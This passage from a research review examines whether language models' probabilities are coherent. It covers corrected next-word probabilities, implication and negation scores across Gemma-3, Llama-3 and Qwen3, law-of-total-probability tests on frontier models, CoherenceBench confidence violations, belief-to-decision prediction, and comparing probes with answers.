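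To correct for this, the researchers estimate the probability that a word is an acceptable continuation. If p is its raw probability, the corrected value is

p̂ = e^C · p / (1 − p + e^C · p)

C is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the most likely next words, taking just enough of them to cover, say, 95% of the probability. e^C is then roughly the number of plausible next words, and the formula multiplies the odds of each word by e^C.

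In one example from Richardson and colleagues, "airplane" has a raw probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With about 53 and 61 candidate words, respectively, their formula gives 0.23 and 0.002. They print 0.58 for the first value, which does not follow from the formula.

The difference can change whether a model passes a test. A model passes an example if the constraint's probability is above the chance level defined earlier. For "exactly one of two", with readings a and b, this requires a + b − 2ab > 0.5, which is true only when one reading is above 0.5 and the other is below. The computer example passes with 0.58 and fails with 0.23.

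The examples come from WordNet and from YAGO, a database of facts about named entities. The table shows the share of examples that the smallest and largest model in each family passed.

| Relation | Example | Gemma-3, 270M to 12B | Llama-3, 1B to 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A retriever is a dog and dogs are mammals, so a retriever is a mammal | 81% to 40% | 53% to 35% | 76% to 56% |
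| Implication | If a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 80% to 45% | 69% to 50% | 83% to 64% |
| Negation | Either "is a dog" or "is not a dog" | 19% to 19% | 23% to 23% | 17% to 21% |
| Exclusive kinds | Either a mammal or a reptile | 49% to 55% | 64% to 60% | 58% to 66% |
| Exclusive places | Paris is either in Germany or in France | 19% to 24% | 32% to 16% | 9% to 13% |

Much of the shortfall in the scores for places comes from the correction rather than from contradictory answers. Richardson and colleagues also tried setting C to the logarithm of the number of likely words, which is never smaller than the entropy and so can only raise the readings. The largest Gemma-3 model then passed 59% of the examples instead of 24%. Raising both readings can turn a failure into a pass only if both were below 0.5 before. So in at least a third of the examples, the original readings supported neither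 country, which is not a contradiction and would have passed a test of "not both".

*Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan) points out that a model can pass consistency checks by committing to neither a statement nor its negation. The paper proposes measuring commitment by adding the probabilities the model assigns to the two. A total near 0 would mean that the model supports neither, and a total near 2 that it supports both.

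The poor results on negation are more robust. The largest Gemma-3 model passed only 17% to 19% of the examples under each of the three corrections the researchers tried.

### Why larger models fail more implications

Implication scores fall as models get larger. Gemma-3 drops from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion, and the other families also decline. The corrected readings for individual examples suggest an explanation other than larger models being less coherent.

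| Beginning of the sentence | Next word | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satsuma is a type of | mandarin | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Satsuma is a type of | fruit | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Ctenocephalides felis is a type of | flea | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Ctenocephalides felis is a type of | insect | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The larger model has probably become better at predicting what people write, rather than losing the information that the cat flea is an insect while learning that it is a flea. Writers tend to choose the more informative word, so "a golden retriever is a dog" is more likely to appear in text than "a golden retriever is a mammal", although both are true.

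The test also makes "mandarin" and "fruit" mutually exclusive, because they compete for the same position, so their raw probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But the implication requires "fruit" to include "mandarin", and so to be at least as probable. The correction doesn't remove this conflict, because it multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor and so can't change which is more probable.

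The smallest model passes many examples trivially because it gives the first part a low reading, such as 0.03 for "mandarin". Across all the implication examples, the average reading for the specific word rose from 0.53 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.70 in the largest, while the average for the broader word fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

Richardson and colleagues also scored the examples on whether both statements are true, a test a model can't pass by rejecting the first one. On this measure, Gemma-3 rose from 39.5% to 40.7% with model size and Qwen3 from 51.6% to 53.3%, so their decline disappeared. Llama-3 still fell, from 60.8% to 43.9%. Llama-3's reading for the specific word also did not rise, so competition between the two words can't fully explain its results, though probability may have shifted to other words.

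The likelier-text explanation therefore fits two of the three families well. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. A cleaner test would ask a separate question about each statement, such as "Is a satsuma a fruit?", so that the two words are no longer compared with each other.

### The law of total probability

Potash did ask separate questions, of seven frontier models, and tested a more demanding rule. The law of total probability states that

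P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

where the sum runs over every possible state z of some unknown factor. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the factor is whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The prompt gives the sources' track records, from which the correct probabilities follow. The Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

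Each model gave these probabilities in separate conversations, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash compared the direct answer for P(X) with the value calculated from the model's other answers and measured the gap in log odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The "lasting" column shows the estimated incoherence that remains after removing noise caused by rewording.

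| Model | Average gap | Lasting incoherence | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

The lasting figure is a root-mean-square, so it gives large gaps extra weight and can exceed the average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's mostly persisted.

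The best two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. All seven also passed the simpler checks in almost every case. The probabilities of a statement and its negation, or of all the states of a factor, typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. These results are very different from the negation results for next-word probabilities. Both the models and the method were different, so the contrast doesn't show which matters more, but it does show that not all language models fail at negation.

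The gaps were near zero when a prompt stated every number and the task was a plain calculation. They were largest when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "almost always") and the target was a claim with several linked parts. In those cases, the gap averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. You also can't tell from the gap which answer is wrong. Among cases with gaps above 0.5, the calculated value was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. Replacing every direct answer with the calculated one would make the numbers coherent but bring them closer to the truth in fewer than half of all cases.

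The lasting estimates come from only 83 cases per model, so their ranges are wide. Gemini's, for example, runs from 0.10 to 0.40.

### Confidence in two-step questions

Calibration is the usual standard for judging a model's stated confidence, but it does not guarantee coherence. A model that is right 40% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.4 to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives three different answers when asked the same question three times, the confidences add up to 1.2, even though only one of the answers can be right.

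Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, built a set of tests around this gap, called CoherenceBench. Their main experiments used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and three measures of confidence:

- the probability the model states for its answer;
- the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether the answer is correct;
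- the share of 16 sampled answers that agree with each other, a method called SliCK.

One test uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" The researchers compare the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it who the director is. Answering the full question requires both steps, so higher confidence on the full question than on the second step counts as a violation.

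| Measure | Calibration error | Two-step questions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | about 5% |
| "True" or "False" | 0.700 | about 5% |
| Agreement of samples | 0.251 | 31.0% |

The first two measures passed because they were almost always near 1, whatever the question. The third was the best calibrated but had the most violations, which supports the claim that calibration and coherence are separate standards. But its calibration error of 0.251 is still large, so it isn't really an example of a well-calibrated but incoherent measure.

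The 31% probably overstates the model's incoherence, partly because of sampling noise. If the true level of agreement were 0.7 for both questions, the full question would still come out ahead by chance in about 42% of cases with 16 samples of each. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not noise because violations increased with more samples, but they showed this for rewordings of a question, not for the two-step test.

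The other reason is that a coherent model can fail the test. Suppose a model misidentifies the director as Anna and has good evidence that Anna was born in Rome. A confidence of 0.9 in "Rome" is reasonable. If the prompt then names the real director, Boris, and the model has little information about his birthplace, a confidence of 0.4 is reasonable too. The answer "Rome" was wrong, but the two confidences don't contradict each other because they concern different people. The rule holds only if the model's answer to the full question depends on the correct first step.

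Matta and colleagues write that a violation refutes the joint assumption that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the measure reflects them faithfully. A violation can be blamed on the model only if the measure passes separate tests of faithfulness. Agreement of samples failed one of these tests, since rewording a question changed the measured agreement by 0.163 on average. By their own standard, the 31% does not yet count against the model, although they call the violations "model-level failures".

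Training may reduce violations whatever their source. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of the study, Matta and colleagues penalised a model when its probabilities allowed a set of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. This improved coherence more than training the model to match its confidence to whether its answers were correct.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for some inconsistency and ask whether a single number can still predict what a model does. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Nine models gave 16 answers per case.

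Three of the answers were estimates of how likely an event was, such as "this patient has kidney disease", and the other 13 were decisions. Twelve of these decisions came in three equivalent forms. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or if the prompt sets the threshold at 20%.

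The researchers assume that each case has one hidden value z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" on decision j is then

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit is the log odds and βⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β on some cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

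For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

These results are compatible with the failures of coherence, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a model accepts the 4-to-1 bet when z is above 40% and refuses it otherwise. Its decisions are perfectly predictable from z, but they conflict with the 20% threshold. Smolin and Wilder found patterns like this in weaker models, which often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. The effect was largely absent in the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Terra. They also asked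 about only one event per case, so their method doesn't test negation, containment or mutual exclusion. A model could give 0.6 to both "has kidney disease" and "does not have kidney disease" without affecting its score.

High predictability is also limited evidence of belief, because a simple formula that turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score could pass the same test. Wilder argues in a blog post that a system's behaviour must also fit some standard of rational belief. The paper applies two such standards, the positive βⱼ and the instructed thresholds, and the strongest models come close to meeting both.

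More capable models are more consistent when researchers ask them for judgements and decisions, whereas Richardson and colleagues' next-word implication scores fall as capability rises. This makes it less likely that the fall reflects a general loss of coherence, although the two studies tested different relations and mostly different models.

### Comparing answers with probes

None of these five studies also trained probes on the same items. Doing so would help locate a fault, since each combination of probe and answer results would suggest a different source.

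| Probe readings | Answers | Likeliest source of the fault | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | Break it on the same items | The model's representation | Both react to the same misleading wording |
| Break the rule | Obey it | The probe | The model resolves the conflict in later layers or while reasoning |
| Obey the rule | Break it | The step from activations to answer | The probe's training labels supplied the relation |
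| Obey the rule | Obey it | None detected | Both are wrong in a consistent way |

Similar violation rates in probes and answers would not show that the violations share a cause. Suppose probes and answers each break a rule on 300 of 1,000 items. If the errors are unrelated, they should coincide on about 90 items (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). An overlap of 250 would be strong evidence of a shared cause, provided the items are about equally hard. If some items are harder for both, the overlap would rise even if the probe and the model failed for separate reasons.

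A probe and the model's answers can both break containment for different reasons. For example, the probe's reading for "mammal" might be too low, while the reading from the model's answers for "dog" might be too high.

The comparison also needs readings from the same point in the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning several times for the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each version. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which version preceded the question. Reasoning can change the model's estimate, so a probe that reads the activations before the reasoning starts could disagree with the final answer even if both are accurate.
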